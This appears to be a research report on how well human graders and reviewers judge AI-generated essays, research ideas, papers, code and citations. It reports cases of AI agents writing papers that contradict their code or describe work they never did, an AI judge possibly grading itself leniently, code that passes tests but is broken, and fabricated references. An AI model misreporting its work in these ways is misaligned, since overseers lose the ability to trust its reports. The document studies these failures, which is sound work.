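| How often two GRE ratings of an essay differ | at most about 0.03 | at least 0.92 | at least 0.81 |
| ETS's standard error | 0.16 | 0.56 | about 0 |
| Attali's experienced graders | 0.27 | 0.25 | impossible (below 0) |

The top row uses ETS's statement that the two ratings of a GRE essay agree about 97% of the time and differ by two or more points less than 1% of the time. These figures probably overstate how well people agree when they score independently. ETS also reports that e-rater agreed with a human grader on these essays more closely than two independent human graders agreed with each other. The bottom row combines the GRE's standard deviation of 0.87 with the finding in Attali's study that 64% of score variance came from differences between essays. This estimate is rough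 because Attali's graders were scoring a different test.

The impossible value shows that the error can't be the same size everywhere, because scores can't vary less than the errors they contain. The error varies partly because the graders gave whole-number scores. Suppose the quality that graders perceive in a model's essays has a standard deviation of 0.3. If the average is 4, about 90% of the essays get a 4 and the variance of the scores is 0.10. If the average is 4.5, half get a 4 and half get a 5, and the variance is 0.25, even though the essays are no more varied. GPT-4o's average was 4.67 and Llama 3's was 4.17, so GPT-4o's scores may have varied more partly because its essays were closer to the boundary between two scores.

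A programme can avoid these assumptions by having two graders independently score a sample of each model's essays. The correlation between their scores estimates reliability for that model.

### Pooling models hides the problem

A study that combines essays from several models will usually report a higher reliability. The total variance of the scores has two parts:

Var(total) = average variance within models + variance of the models' averages

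Across all ten GRE models, the total variance is 0.96, and about two-thirds of it comes from differences between the models' averages. With ETS's error variance of 0.16, reliability would be 0.83, higher than ETS reports for test-takers. But the graders would be no better at distinguishing one Llama 3 essay from another.

Much of the spread comes from a single weak model, Llama 1. Without it, the total variance drops to 0.41 and reliability to 0.61. A project could therefore raise its reported reliability just by adding an obsolete model to the set. It would have to report reliability separately for each model to show whether graders can tell good responses from bad ones by the same model.

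### How graders can agree on most responses and still have a low kappa

Many studies measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of responses on which the graders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned their usual mix of scores at random. When most responses get the same score, p_e is high and kappa has little room to rise.

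Suppose two graders agree on 80% of essays, and both use the mix of scores that the GRE graders gave each model.

| Essays by | Agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80% | 45% | 0.64 |
| Llama 3 | 80% | 71% | 0.32 |

The same thing happens with real graders. Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026), in *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, compared feedback on 90 short student answers in an introductory programming course. Nine teaching assistants wrote 270 pieces of feedback and OpenAI's o1 wrote 90. Three of the researchers scored all of it from 0 to 2 on each of five criteria, without knowing its source. They measured their agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises a two-point disagreement more than a one-point one.

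| Criterion | Exact agreement between pairs of graders | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational tone | 92% to 94% | 0.24 to 0.46 |
| Not revealing the answer | 77% to 80% | 0.67 to 0.75 |

The graders agreed most often on tone, yet kappa was much lower there because nearly all the feedback earned a 2. The pair who agreed most often on tone had the lowest kappa.

Even when scores bunch together, a low kappa can reflect real disagreement between graders. In the Llama 3 example, if nearly all the scores other than 4 are 5s, at least one grader gives a 5 to about 27.5% of the essays, but both give a 5 to only 7.5%. The graders agree that most essays deserve a 4, but they mostly disagree about which ones are better. If the exceptions were flawed proofs instead of slightly better essays, this disagreement would be a serious failure. A grading report should therefore include the distribution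 of scores and the agreement on the rarer scores alongside kappa.

### Are the responses alike, or are graders playing safe?

Scores can bunch together because the responses are equally good, because the scale is too coarse to separate them, or because graders choose a safe score near the middle. The GRE graders were generally willing to score outside the middle, since they gave 78% of Llama 1's essays a 2 or lower. They may still have been cautious near the top, where no model earned a 6 on more than 6.5% of its essays.

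Weakening an essay's argument while keeping its language would also test for such caution. If graders still give the weakened essays a 4, the bunching doesn't show that the originals were equally good. Mixing in human essays that a panel has already scored from 3 to 6 would help too. Graders who use the whole range for those essays but not for the AI ones are probably responding to real similarity, although they could still be missing differences that occur only among AI essays.

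The newer models' essays on each question were close in meaning, though much less so in wording. Zhong and colleagues measured closeness in meaning with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text means. Llama 1's essays varied the most, about as much as the test-takers', and their scores had almost the same standard deviation as the test-takers' scores (0.86 and 0.87). The study's design encouraged similar essays by giving each model the same instructions 100 times and setting randomness fairly low for every model except Bard. Essays that different people got from the same chatbot would probably vary more.

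Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argued more broadly in *Artificial Hivemind* that language models produce uniform work. They gave models 100 open-ended requests taken from real chatbot conversations and collected 50 responses to each at a higher randomness setting. They then compared the responses by the similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 for identical texts. For 25 leading models, the average similarity among one model's responses to a request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from different models were also similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success.

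A similarity of 0.8 is less striking than it looks beside the roughly 0.1 found for responses to unrelated requests, because any two answers to the same request will share a topic and vocabulary. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. A revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes its comparison with unrelated responses as only a reference for the scale.

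Neither team measured how varied people's answers are. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowdworkers, but suspected that most of the submissions came from chatbots. When the team asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the responses compared it to a river. Many people might also choose this ancient comparison, so the figure alone doesn't show that the models lack imagination.

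Similar wording or ideas also don't imply equal quality. Two proofs can differ by one sign, yet only one is correct. Conversely, essays with different arguments can all deserve a 4. Similar text can make it more plausible that responses are equally good, but only a careful check of the content can show that they are.

Chen and colleagues' ratings are closer to what a grading programme needs because they measure quality. On a scale from 0 to 10, 79% of o1's feedback scored 8 or higher, compared with 62% of the teaching assistants', and o1's scores were less spread out. But this compares one model with nine teaching assistants, whose averages ranged from 5.97 to 9.63, so much of the human spread comes from differences between the assistants. Similarly, much of the spread in the pooled GRE scores comes from differences between models. Each assistant's feedback may have been more uniform than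 the combined figures suggest.

### Ways to spread the scores out

A programme can add levels where the responses bunch together, for example half points between 4 and 6. Some proof-grading projects use tiered scales for a similar purpose. This helps if graders can see differences that whole-number scores can't record, but otherwise it only records their errors in more detail. Experts would also have to write a description and find anchors for every new level. Chen and colleagues began with four levels per criterion and dropped to three because they couldn't reliably tell four apart. They later concluded that finer distinctions would be most useful between 1 and 2, where most of the feedback fell. Adding levels only near the top of the scale might therefore work better than adding them throughout.

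In paired comparison, graders choose the better of two responses instead of assigning each a level, and a statistical model turns many such choices into a ranking. But 100 essays on one question make 4,950 possible pairs, so a programme would usually have to compare only a sample. Small differences also take many judgments to detect. ETS puts the standard error of a difference between two GRE writing scores at 0.57. If one essay is really 0.2 points better than another and a grader's comparison has that much error, the grader will choose the better essay only about 64% of the time. A majority of 25 independent graders would be right about 92% of the time.

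Jiang and colleagues collected 25 judgments on each of 500 pairs of responses, and the annotators were often split. More judgments can't settle such cases if people want different things from an open-ended answer. Paired comparison also can't show whether either response is good enough to pass, unless some comparisons include anchors with known scores. If two responses seem equally sound, graders may choose the more polished one, which would produce a clear ranking of polish rather than soundness.

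Counting errors can separate responses that earn the same score. Of two essays that both earn a 4, one may contain no false claims and the other three. Counting also reveals faults that a total score hides. Chen and colleagues considered feedback with a total of 8 or more generally acceptable, but any feedback with a 0 on one criterion unacceptable. Feedback that gets a 0 for giving away the answer can still total 8 if it earns full marks on the other four criteria. The main drawback of counting is the time it takes, since graders have to check each claim or step. They also need rules for what counts as one error and how much a fatal error outweighs a trivial one. Longer responses give graders more places to find errors, so raw counts can penalise thoroughness. Once a model makes few errors that graders can find, the counts also bunch together at zero.

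Choosing harder tasks increases the real differences between responses. If graders give pass-or-fail verdicts and a model succeeds on a share p of the tasks, the variance of the verdicts is p(1 − p). This is about 0.05 when the model succeeds 95% of the time and 0.25 when it succeeds half the time. But a test made of harder tasks no longer measures the model's ordinary work, so this remedy doesn't help someone who has to grade that work.

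Suitable tasks can also be hard to identify. Chen and colleagues expected some student answers to be hard to write feedback for, but every answer received at least one piece of feedback that scored 8 or higher. They also found no correlation between how difficult a question was for students and how easy it was to write feedback on it. Choosing the questions that students find hardest may therefore not spread out an AI system's scores. Tasks hard enough to expose differences between AI responses may also be hard to grade. Error variance would then rise along with true variance, and reliability might not improve.

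## Expert ratings of AI research checked against a harder test

Research can be checked again after experts rate it, which seldom happens with essays. Someone can carry out a proposed idea, trace a method to the paper it came from, or compare a finished paper with the code behind it. In studies that made such checks, experts seem to have overrated AI-written ideas when they had only a proposal to read, but they were strict with finished papers and code. None of the studies gave the experts calibration sessions. The experts relied on habits from years of reading other people's work, which is also where Attali says graders get their sense of quality.

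### AI ideas before and after researchers tried them

In an earlier experiment, Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford had experts in natural language processing (NLP) score research ideas without knowing whether a person or a language model had written them. The experts rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ones. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then tested how those ideas turned out in practice.

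They recruited 43 researchers, asked for their preferred topics, and randomly assigned each an idea on one of those topics. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. The researchers had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper, and spent 103 hours on average. They could change details such as the dataset but not the core method. A new group of 58 expert reviewers then scored the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from, and wrote 181 reviews, about four per project.

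The table shows average scores, on a scale of 1 to 10, before and after the researchers carried out the ideas. The p-values are from tests of whether scores changed more for AI ideas than for human ones, and Si and colleagues corrected them for testing several measures at once.

| Measure | Human ideas | AI ideas | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 to 4.90 (−0.01) | 5.78 to 4.73 (−1.05) | 0.025 |
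| Excitement | 4.40 to 4.48 (+0.08) | 5.65 to 3.90 (−1.76) | 0.001 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 to 4.78 (−0.05) | 6.00 to 4.13 (−1.88) | 0.003 |
| Overall | 4.60 to 3.97 (−0.63) | 5.38 to 3.41 (−1.98) | 0.004 |

AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than human ideas' scores on all four measures. On overall quality, AI ideas went from 0.79 points ahead to 0.56 points behind, a relative drop of 1.35 points. Their initial lead was significant on every measure, but their later deficit was not significant on any of them when Si and colleagues ran t-tests that counted each idea once. When they counted all 181 reviews separately, human ideas scored significantly higher on everything except novelty. The first analysis is safer because several reviews of the same paper are not independent evidence. The experts' initial preference for AI ideas disappeared in the harder test, but it is uncertain whether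 the AI ideas were actually worse.

### Why the AI ideas fell further

Harsher reviewing in the second group would not explain the difference between the changes in human and AI scores. It would have lowered both, so it cancels out when one change is subtracted from the other. The second group also came from a similar population and followed similar guidelines, and human ideas kept almost the same scores on three of the four measures.

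Another possibility is that the researchers weakened the AI ideas while carrying them out. They made about as many changes to AI ideas (3.1 on average) as to human ones (2.9). But six AI ideas, and no human ones, called for human evaluation, which the researchers replaced with automated scoring to save time and money. When Si and colleagues excluded those six ideas, scores for AI ideas still fell significantly more than scores for human ideas. Researchers also spent less time on AI ideas, an average of 94 hours versus 113. This probably mattered little, since reviewers gave both groups nearly the same scores for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea.

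The six altered ideas show how a proposal can mislead an expert. One called for native speakers and cultural experts to rate a model's answers, and a reviewer of the proposal thought this could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. A person who proposes such a study probably has some idea of how hard it is to recruit the participants. A language model can generate the same proposal with no more effort than it takes to write a tailored job letter for an applicant. Ambition may therefore be a less valid cue in AI proposals than in human ones.

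Reviewers also apply stricter standards to finished work. They noticed weak baselines, unsuitable metrics and heavy computing requirements that reviewers of the proposals had rarely mentioned. This may explain why human ideas lost 0.63 points overall. It can explain the larger drop for AI ideas only if those ideas had more of the faults that appear when an idea is carried out, in which case the first reviewers had overrated them.

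Another explanation, that execution blurs the differences between ideas, is harder to rule out. A finished paper's score also depends on the researcher's skill and on luck, and in most cases proposal scores only weakly predicted paper scores. If execution does blur the differences, the group that started higher will fall further even if the original scores were right. But the proposal reviewers had been asked to predict how well each method would work, and their higher expectations for AI ideas did not come true. Their ratings were therefore a poor guide to which research would succeed, whatever the reason.

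All the ideas were about how to prompt language models, and the AI system is now old. People carried out every project and wrote every paper, so the later reviewers judged AI ideas but not AI-written papers.

### Searching for borrowed methods

The AI ideas' novelty scores fell by a point after execution, even though executing an idea should not make it less novel. Perhaps some of the ideas were less new than they looked. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, investigated this by telling 13 experts to presume plagiarism and search for it.

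The experts examined 50 AI-written research documents. Thirty-six were new proposals that Gupta and Pruthi generated with the code from Si's earlier experiment. Twelve experts each named a topic they knew well, received five proposals on it and rated three. The other 14 documents were published showcases, four from Si's team and ten from The AI Scientist, a system that automates machine-learning research. The experts scored documents from 1 to 5. They gave a 5 if the method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and a 4 if a significant part of the method came from two or three earlier papers. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the earlier papers' authors to verify every score of 4 or 5.

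These authors confirmed seven 5s and five 4s, so 24% of the documents had copied or heavily borrowed their methods without credit. Six more documents scored 4 or 5, but nobody could confirm those scores because the authors were unreachable. Including these documents brings the share to 36%.

The published counts imply that the original authors checked the accusations against 18 documents and lowered six of the scores below 4. So a third of the checked accusations failed, as one might expect when the experts making them had been told to presume guilt. The original authors were not neutral either. They knew their own methods best, but they may also have been quick to see their influence in someone else's work.

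One of the confirmed cases was a showcase proposal, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification". It followed a 2023 paper by Lin, Trivedi and Sun step by step but used different terms, such as "resonance graph" for the paper's weighted adjacency matrix. The expert reviewers in Si's earlier experiment had not noticed the source. Reviewers rating novelty tend to compare a proposal with papers they remember, and unfamiliar terms make them less likely to think of the right one. The new instruction made experts look for a source instead of relying on memory.

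Gupta and Pruthi's tests of plagiarism detectors also suggest that finding the source is the hard part. They had GPT-4o disguise the methods of 480 published papers as new proposals. When two language models received a proposal together with its source, each recognised the copying about 89% of the time. When they had to find the source through an academic search engine, one succeeded 51% of the time and the other 69%. In a smaller test, Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, caught none of 36 disguised proposals. An uncredited method is harder for a grader to check than an invented reference because there is no citation to look up.

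The second study changed more than the instruction. It used different experts and mostly new documents, and most of the experts worked on topics they had named themselves. A cleaner test would give the same documents to two randomly chosen groups of experts, one rating novelty as usual and the other searching for sources.

The study also had no human-written documents for comparison. Researchers often combine existing methods, so experts looking for plagiarism might give many human proposals a 4 as well. If they flagged 5% of human proposals, the problem would be specific to AI proposals. If they flagged 24%, the study would show only that ordinary novelty ratings miss borrowed methods, whoever wrote the proposal, and not that experience with human work had prepared experts badly for AI work. To settle this, researchers would need to have experts rate a mix of human and AI proposals without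 knowing which were which. In this study, the experts knew that every document was AI-generated.

### Research plans that nobody carried out

Human experts do not always prefer AI proposals. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026) compared one-page plans for eight research projects. For each project, an expert supplied the title, background and goal, a graduate student or postdoctoral researcher wrote one plan, and three chatbots from mid-2025 wrote one each. ChatGPT corrected the grammar of the human plans so that language mistakes would not reveal which plans were human.

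Four senior researchers, who also co-authored the study, and two newer AI models scored all 32 plans from 1 to 5 without being told who had written them.

| Reviewer | Human-written plans | AI-written plans |
|---|---|---|
| Four human reviewers | 3.52 | 3.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.59 | 4.47 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 3.47 | 4.41 |

The human and AI reviewers agreed closely on the human-written plans, but the AI reviewers scored the AI-written plans almost a point higher than the human reviewers did. The gap between human and AI plans was widest for clarity and resource planning and narrowest for whether the methods suited the goal. The human reviewers slightly preferred the human plans on methods (3.72 compared with 3.46) and the AI plans on clarity and resource planning.

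These reviewers took polish as a sign of AI authorship. They suspected AI when a plan looked "too clean", followed a rigid five-step structure or had a timeline in round numbers. They correctly identified 79% of the AI plans and 72% of the human ones, so the scoring was only partly blind. They also guessed each plan's origin before scoring it, which may have affected the score. When Liu and colleagues had an AI reviewer score the plans before guessing, it still preferred the AI plans, but they did not test this order with the human reviewers.

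Nobody carried out the plans, so, as with the GRE graders' scores for AI essays, there is no independent measure of quality to show whether the physicists were right. We therefore can't conclude that they resisted a style that swayed the AI reviewers. Reviewers in Si's experiments had also judged proposals carefully and without knowing their source, and their preference disappeared once there were results to examine.

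Eight projects is also a small sample. The human reviewers preferred the human plan in five of them, and the AI plans did best where the human plan was weak. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between a human plan's score and the AI plans' lead over it. But the lead is calculated by subtracting the human plan's score, so a strong negative correlation would appear even if the quality of the human and AI plans was unrelated.

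### Papers written entirely by AI agents

AI agents, which are AI systems that can run programs and work through many steps on their own, can now carry out a research project and write the paper. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, six days to work, and $3,000 to spend on the model. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would. They were unusually well qualified to do so because they had spent months on the same questions.

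The reviewers rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One of them, Viet Nguyen, objected that the agent made "a huge leap" when it tried a few unsuccessful signals and concluded that no useful signal existed. The reviewers also complained about hand-picked data and conclusions that did not follow from the evidence. These faults were substantive, and the reviewers had to read closely to find them.

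The rejections provide little evidence that experts can recognize weak research when it is well written, because these papers were poorly written. They scored 1 and 2 out of 4 for clarity, even though the agents had rewritten them for readability. David Africa, another reviewer, found one paper "dense and heavily hedged". Bad writing and weak research went together, as they often do in human work, so a reviewer who relied on style would have rejected these papers too. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question.

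AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections during the project. But they listed the most damaging ones alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as similarly important. The agents' own reviews mostly recommended "weak reject", a milder verdict than the experts gave. The human experts' advantage seems to have been judging how much each fault mattered.

Reviewers who read only a paper have little chance of noticing that it misreports the work behind it. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had nine agents each write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, in directions that the original authors had proposed. They compared every follow-up with the agent's code and records. Of the 135 follow-ups, 114 failed this integrity check. In 90 the text did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the records, and 68 described work that the agent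 had not done.

A single failed item was enough to fail a paper, but this strictness does not explain most of the 114 failures, because 104 papers would still have failed if the pass mark had been 90% of the items. A larger concern is that the judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also one of the nine agents. Astra's own papers did best, with 11 of 15 passing, and this may be partly because it graded its own work leniently. Scientists had reviewed and edited the rubrics, but no human-written papers went through the same check. Published papers do not always match their code either, so the results do not show how much less reliable the agents were than people.

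Claude Opus 4.8 took part in both projects, with quite different results. Kirgis and colleagues read its logs and code and found no sign that it had hidden or misrepresented results to support a stronger conclusion. In Lee and colleagues' project, all 15 of its papers failed, and nine reported work it had not done. The difference may be partly one of definition, since a paper can fail to match its code without any attempt to make the results look better. Kirgis and colleagues had also instructed the main agent to check its assistants' work, and it caught five false or misleading reports before they reached the final draft.

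An expert can be too generous even when grading how the work was done. *BIABench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents analyze biological images, had an expert apply a detailed rubric to 20 submissions. Five submissions had outcome scores below 0.1, but the expert scored their process at 0.74 to 0.82. The rubric measured whether an agent had conducted and reported the analysis professionally, which nearly every agent did.

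This resembles the loss of cue validity in the lens model. A person who documents an analysis well has usually done it competently, so graders can identify good results with a rubric that rewards good procedure. For these agents, professional conduct was only weakly related to the outcome. The rubric was at least partly at fault, because even a grader who followed it perfectly would have given these failed analyses high scores. The study had only one expert and no human submissions for comparison, so it is unclear whether the rubric would have worked better on people's analyses.

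### Code that passes the tests

With computer code, the usual order is reversed, because an automated test comes first and the expert provides the stricter check. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports one such study by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR used problems from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults with automated tests for judging each repair. It recruited four maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes enter a shared software project, to review 296 AI-written repairs from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers worked on three of the projects in the collection and did not know whether a person or a machine had written each repair.

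They also reviewed 47 human repairs that the projects had accepted years before and approved only 68% of them. This baseline is needed because some rejections of AI repairs only reflect differences in judgment between maintainers, not faults in the AI. Academic reviewers disagree in the same way. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments at the NeurIPS conference suggesting that about half the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review were repeated.

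METR adjusted for this by dividing the maintainers' approval rates by 68%, so a model with 34% of its repairs approved would score 50%. Even after the adjustment, approval rates were 24 percentage points lower on average than the automated tests' pass rates, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI repairs that passed the tests. Some of these repairs were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke different parts of the program or did not fix the original problem.

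By contrast, a smaller check found that maintainers were seldom fooled by AI code that had failed automated tests. They reviewed 31 such repairs, covering 27 software problems, and approved a valid repair for only one of those problems. The sample is small, but this is a rare case in which the work experts reviewed had already been through an independent test.

The study is encouraging evidence about graders, because maintainers who had learned to review other people's code still found serious faults in AI code that had passed its tests. It does not show that people write better code than these models, because each model had one attempt, while the human repairs had usually been through rounds of feedback. The maintainers may also have recognised some of those repairs, and the models are no longer current.

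### Anchors with a known outcome

Experts' habits seem to fail on AI work mainly when what they are reading doesn't contain the evidence of its quality. Readers of a proposal can't tell how well the method will work, because nobody has run the experiments. A maintainer reviewing code can follow what it does. This fits the argument that graders who verify the work are less affected by changes in style. The comparison is loose, however, because the studies also differ in field, AI model and how well the experts knew the subject.

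Si and colleagues' results suggest that experts can score a proposal too generously when they have only read it. A training programme could therefore use a different kind of anchor for grading: AI proposals that researchers have already carried out. Graders would score each proposal, learn how it turned out, and discuss which features had misled them. The discussion matters because Karelaia and Hogarth found that people learned little from outcomes alone.

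Si and colleagues have released their data, so a small trial is possible. One group of reviewers could study some of the 24 AI ideas and their results, then score the rest, while a second group prepared with human ideas instead. The second group is essential because studying any finished projects might make reviewers more cautious about every proposal. The trial would succeed only if the first group became better at telling which AI ideas would work, not just more cautious. With so few ideas and such noisy outcomes, the trial could detect only a large improvement.

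## Audits of invented citations that reviewers missed

AI-written text sometimes cites papers that don't exist. A grader who learned from human work can easily miss these citations because their format is usually perfect. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains that language models combine the names of real researchers with plausible titles and prestigious journals or conferences. Usually, the only way to find the error is to look the reference up. Graders had little reason to do this with human work, because human authors have always misspelt titles and copied wrong dates but rarely cited a source that didn't exist.

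*The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, by Naddaf and Quill, describes how the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac learned from a Google Scholar alert that a dental journal had cited him. He didn't recognise the reference, although its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021.

Whether a source exists is a matter of fact, so an audit doesn't need another expert's opinion to show what reviewers missed. The studies of blind scoring had no comparable factual standard.

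### The RefChecker audit

In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) checked the final versions of papers accepted by four leading conferences: ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in machine learning, and USENIX Security in computer security. They used RefChecker, a free tool they built for the purpose.

According to Russinovich's documentation, *RefChecker* first looks up each reference in several databases of academic papers. A reference goes on to a second stage if no database lists it, if its link or identifier fails or leads to a different paper, or if it has at least three authors and fewer than 60% of them match. A language model then searches the web for the title and authors and judges whether the reference is likely to be fabricated.

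The audit counted only sources that don't exist and author lists that are substantially wrong, not minor errors such as a wrong year or a variant spelling of a name. It usually flagged fewer than 1% of references. But because papers have many references, about one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security in 2025 had at least two that were probably invented. Some had five or more, and some of the affected papers had won awards.

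When errors are this rare, even a few false alarms can matter a lot. If every paper had 50 references, all of them real, and the tool wrongly flagged 0.7% of them at random, about one paper in twenty would have two or more flags. But a constant rate of false alarms can't explain all of the findings, because Russinovich and colleagues also found that the rates at several conferences rose after ChatGPT's release.

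### GPTZero's scans of two conferences

GPTZero, whose AI-text detector Kusumegi and colleagues used as a cross-check, also sells a tool for finding invented references. The company therefore benefits if its own scans make the problem look serious.

In *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions*, Esau, Shmatko and colleagues scanned 300 of about 20,000 papers submitted to the conference. Three to five reviewers had already read each of the 300. Fifty of the papers (17%) contained at least one invented reference. Some accounts report 50 invented references, probably because GPTZero's table shows one example from each paper, but the total number of invented references could be higher. The 17% rate would be a fair estimate for the whole conference only if the 300 papers were a random sample.

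GPTZero then scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues list 100 invented references in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*. Their introduction gives the number of affected papers as 51, but the table heading gives 53. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* repeats the figure of 51, while Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, went through the table case by case and counted 53. Either number is about 1.1% of the papers scanned.

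The audits of similar conferences in 2025 give quite different rates.

| Audit | What counted as a failure | Papers affected in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Russinovich and colleagues | No such work, or substantially wrong authors | About 5% of NeurIPS and USENIX Security papers had two or more likely cases |
| Xu and colleagues | No source with a closely matching title | 1.61% of papers at eight AI and security venues had at least one |
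| Shmatko and colleagues | Flagged by GPTZero and confirmed by its staff | 1.1% of NeurIPS papers had at least one |

Xu and colleagues compared only titles, so a citation with a real title and invented authors would pass their test but fail RefChecker's. GPTZero's list is probably incomplete, since the company says it found hundreds of cases but published 100. The 1.1% is therefore better read as a minimum.

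### Which invented references pass a glance

Ansari sorted GPTZero's 100 cases by their most obvious fault.

| Main fault | Cases | Example | What a quick look would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything is invented | 66 | A conference paper on recognising objects with event cameras | The title suits the field |
| Real and invented details are mixed | 27 | Nine real co-authors with a title they didn't publish | The names are familiar |
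| The identifier belongs to another paper | 4 | A working link to an unrelated preprint | The link works |
| The author left a placeholder | 2 | "Firstname Lastname and Others" | Something is obviously wrong |
| The title is plausible but untraceable | 1 | An article on GPT-2 under a name that suggests a known researcher | It sounds like that researcher's work |

Many references had more than one fault. Ansari gave secondary labels to 63 of them for a plausible but untraceable title and to 29 for an identifier that belonged to another paper. A reviewer who only clicks the link or recognises the authors could therefore be falsely reassured, so the reviewer has to confirm that the title, authors, venue and identifier all belong to the same source.

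The categories are less precise than the percentages make them look. Ansari sorted the references alone over three days, using GPTZero's notes as a guide. He reports that every reference combined several kinds of deception, but his method nearly guaranteed that result because he gave each one both a main and a secondary label.

Ansari argues that invented references get past reviewers because they pass the quick checks a busy reviewer might make. This is essentially the lens model's explanation, with a familiar name or a suitable title as a cue. But the two placeholders fail even the quickest check, and so does a reference whose authors are "John Smith and Jane Doe". At least three reviewers assessed each of these papers. The simplest explanation is that nobody read those references. If so, their convincing format had little to do with the failure.

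The training reviewers need depends on why they missed the invented citations. Those who read the reference list and found a fake convincing need to learn that format and familiar names are weak evidence that a citation is real, while those who never read the list need a reason and enough time to do so.

### What the misses show about reviewers

Reviewers seldom regard checking references as their job. In a survey of researchers by Xu and colleagues, which received 94 valid responses, 76.7% of those who review papers said they don't check references thoroughly. Among authors, 41.5% admitted copying formatted references without checking them, so authors and reviewers may each be relying on the other to check.

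The NeurIPS board says it instructed reviewers in 2025 to flag hallucinations, according to a statement quoted in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* (Goldman, 2026). Reviewers evidently still missed some. But a general request to flag hallucinations is much weaker preparation than practice at finding errors, and reviewers may not have thought it meant looking up dozens of references.

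Accepted papers also contain only the invented references that reviewers missed, so they can't show what share reviewers caught. If reviewers had found 900 others and the conference had rejected those papers, they would have caught 90%, yet GPTZero would have found the same 100 cases as if they had caught none. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), which found nearly 300 papers with invented references at language-technology conferences, has the same limitation because it mainly examined accepted papers. It calls for conferences to make rejected papers and their reviews public.

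The ICLR scan is more useful here because it covers papers that had not yet been accepted or rejected. Most of the submissions in GPTZero's table had an average rating of 4.5 or lower on a ten-point scale, though two averaged 8. Where reviewers missed an invented reference, the low ratings were presumably for other reasons. A researcher could use ICLR's published reviews to count how many reviewers mentioned the reference problem.

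Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, found something similar at arXiv, whose moderators reject some submissions. By August 2025, invented references were 4.5 times as common in rejected manuscripts as in accepted ones. The moderators don't systematically check references, so they were probably reacting to other faults in the same manuscripts. An estimated 78.8% of invented references still got through moderation.

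The closest estimate of how often journals miss invented citations comes from Zhao and colleagues, who traced 2,241 biology preprints containing references they couldn't match to any source. In the published versions, 85.3% of those references remained. This figure may overstate the miss rate, because the sample excludes preprints that journals rejected and some of the unmatched references may be real sources that databases don't list. It could also understate the rate, because authors may have removed some invented references without prompting from a reviewer.

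### How common bad references were before chatbots

Untraceable references existed long before chatbots. Xu and colleagues examined 2.2 million citations in 56,381 papers. From 2020 to 2024, an average of 0.89% of papers had at least one invalid citation, compared with 1.61% in 2025. The earlier rate is more than half of the 2025 rate, so an untraceable reference in a single paper does not prove that AI wrote it.

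Zhao and colleagues dealt with this by measuring only the increase. They checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and recorded what share had titles they couldn't find. This share was fairly stable until late 2022, which gave them a baseline for ordinary errors and gaps in the databases. They attributed the later excess to AI:

estimated share invented = share unmatched now − share unmatched before chatbots

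By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central's published medical and biological papers, and 1.91% on SSRN, the social-science archive. Fields with more signs of AI writing tended to have more invented references (the correlation across arXiv subfields was 0.44). This supports AI use as the explanation, but it can't show what produced any particular reference.

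The rise is steeper in medicine. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) describes an audit in *The Lancet* in which Topaz and colleagues found a fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 papers in 2023 and one of every 277 in early 2026. They list fraudulent paper mills and deliberate manipulation as possible causes alongside AI.

At these rates, a correctly formatted reference in a published paper is still a very good sign that the source exists. A reviewer who assumes it does will be right more than 98% of the time in most of these collections.

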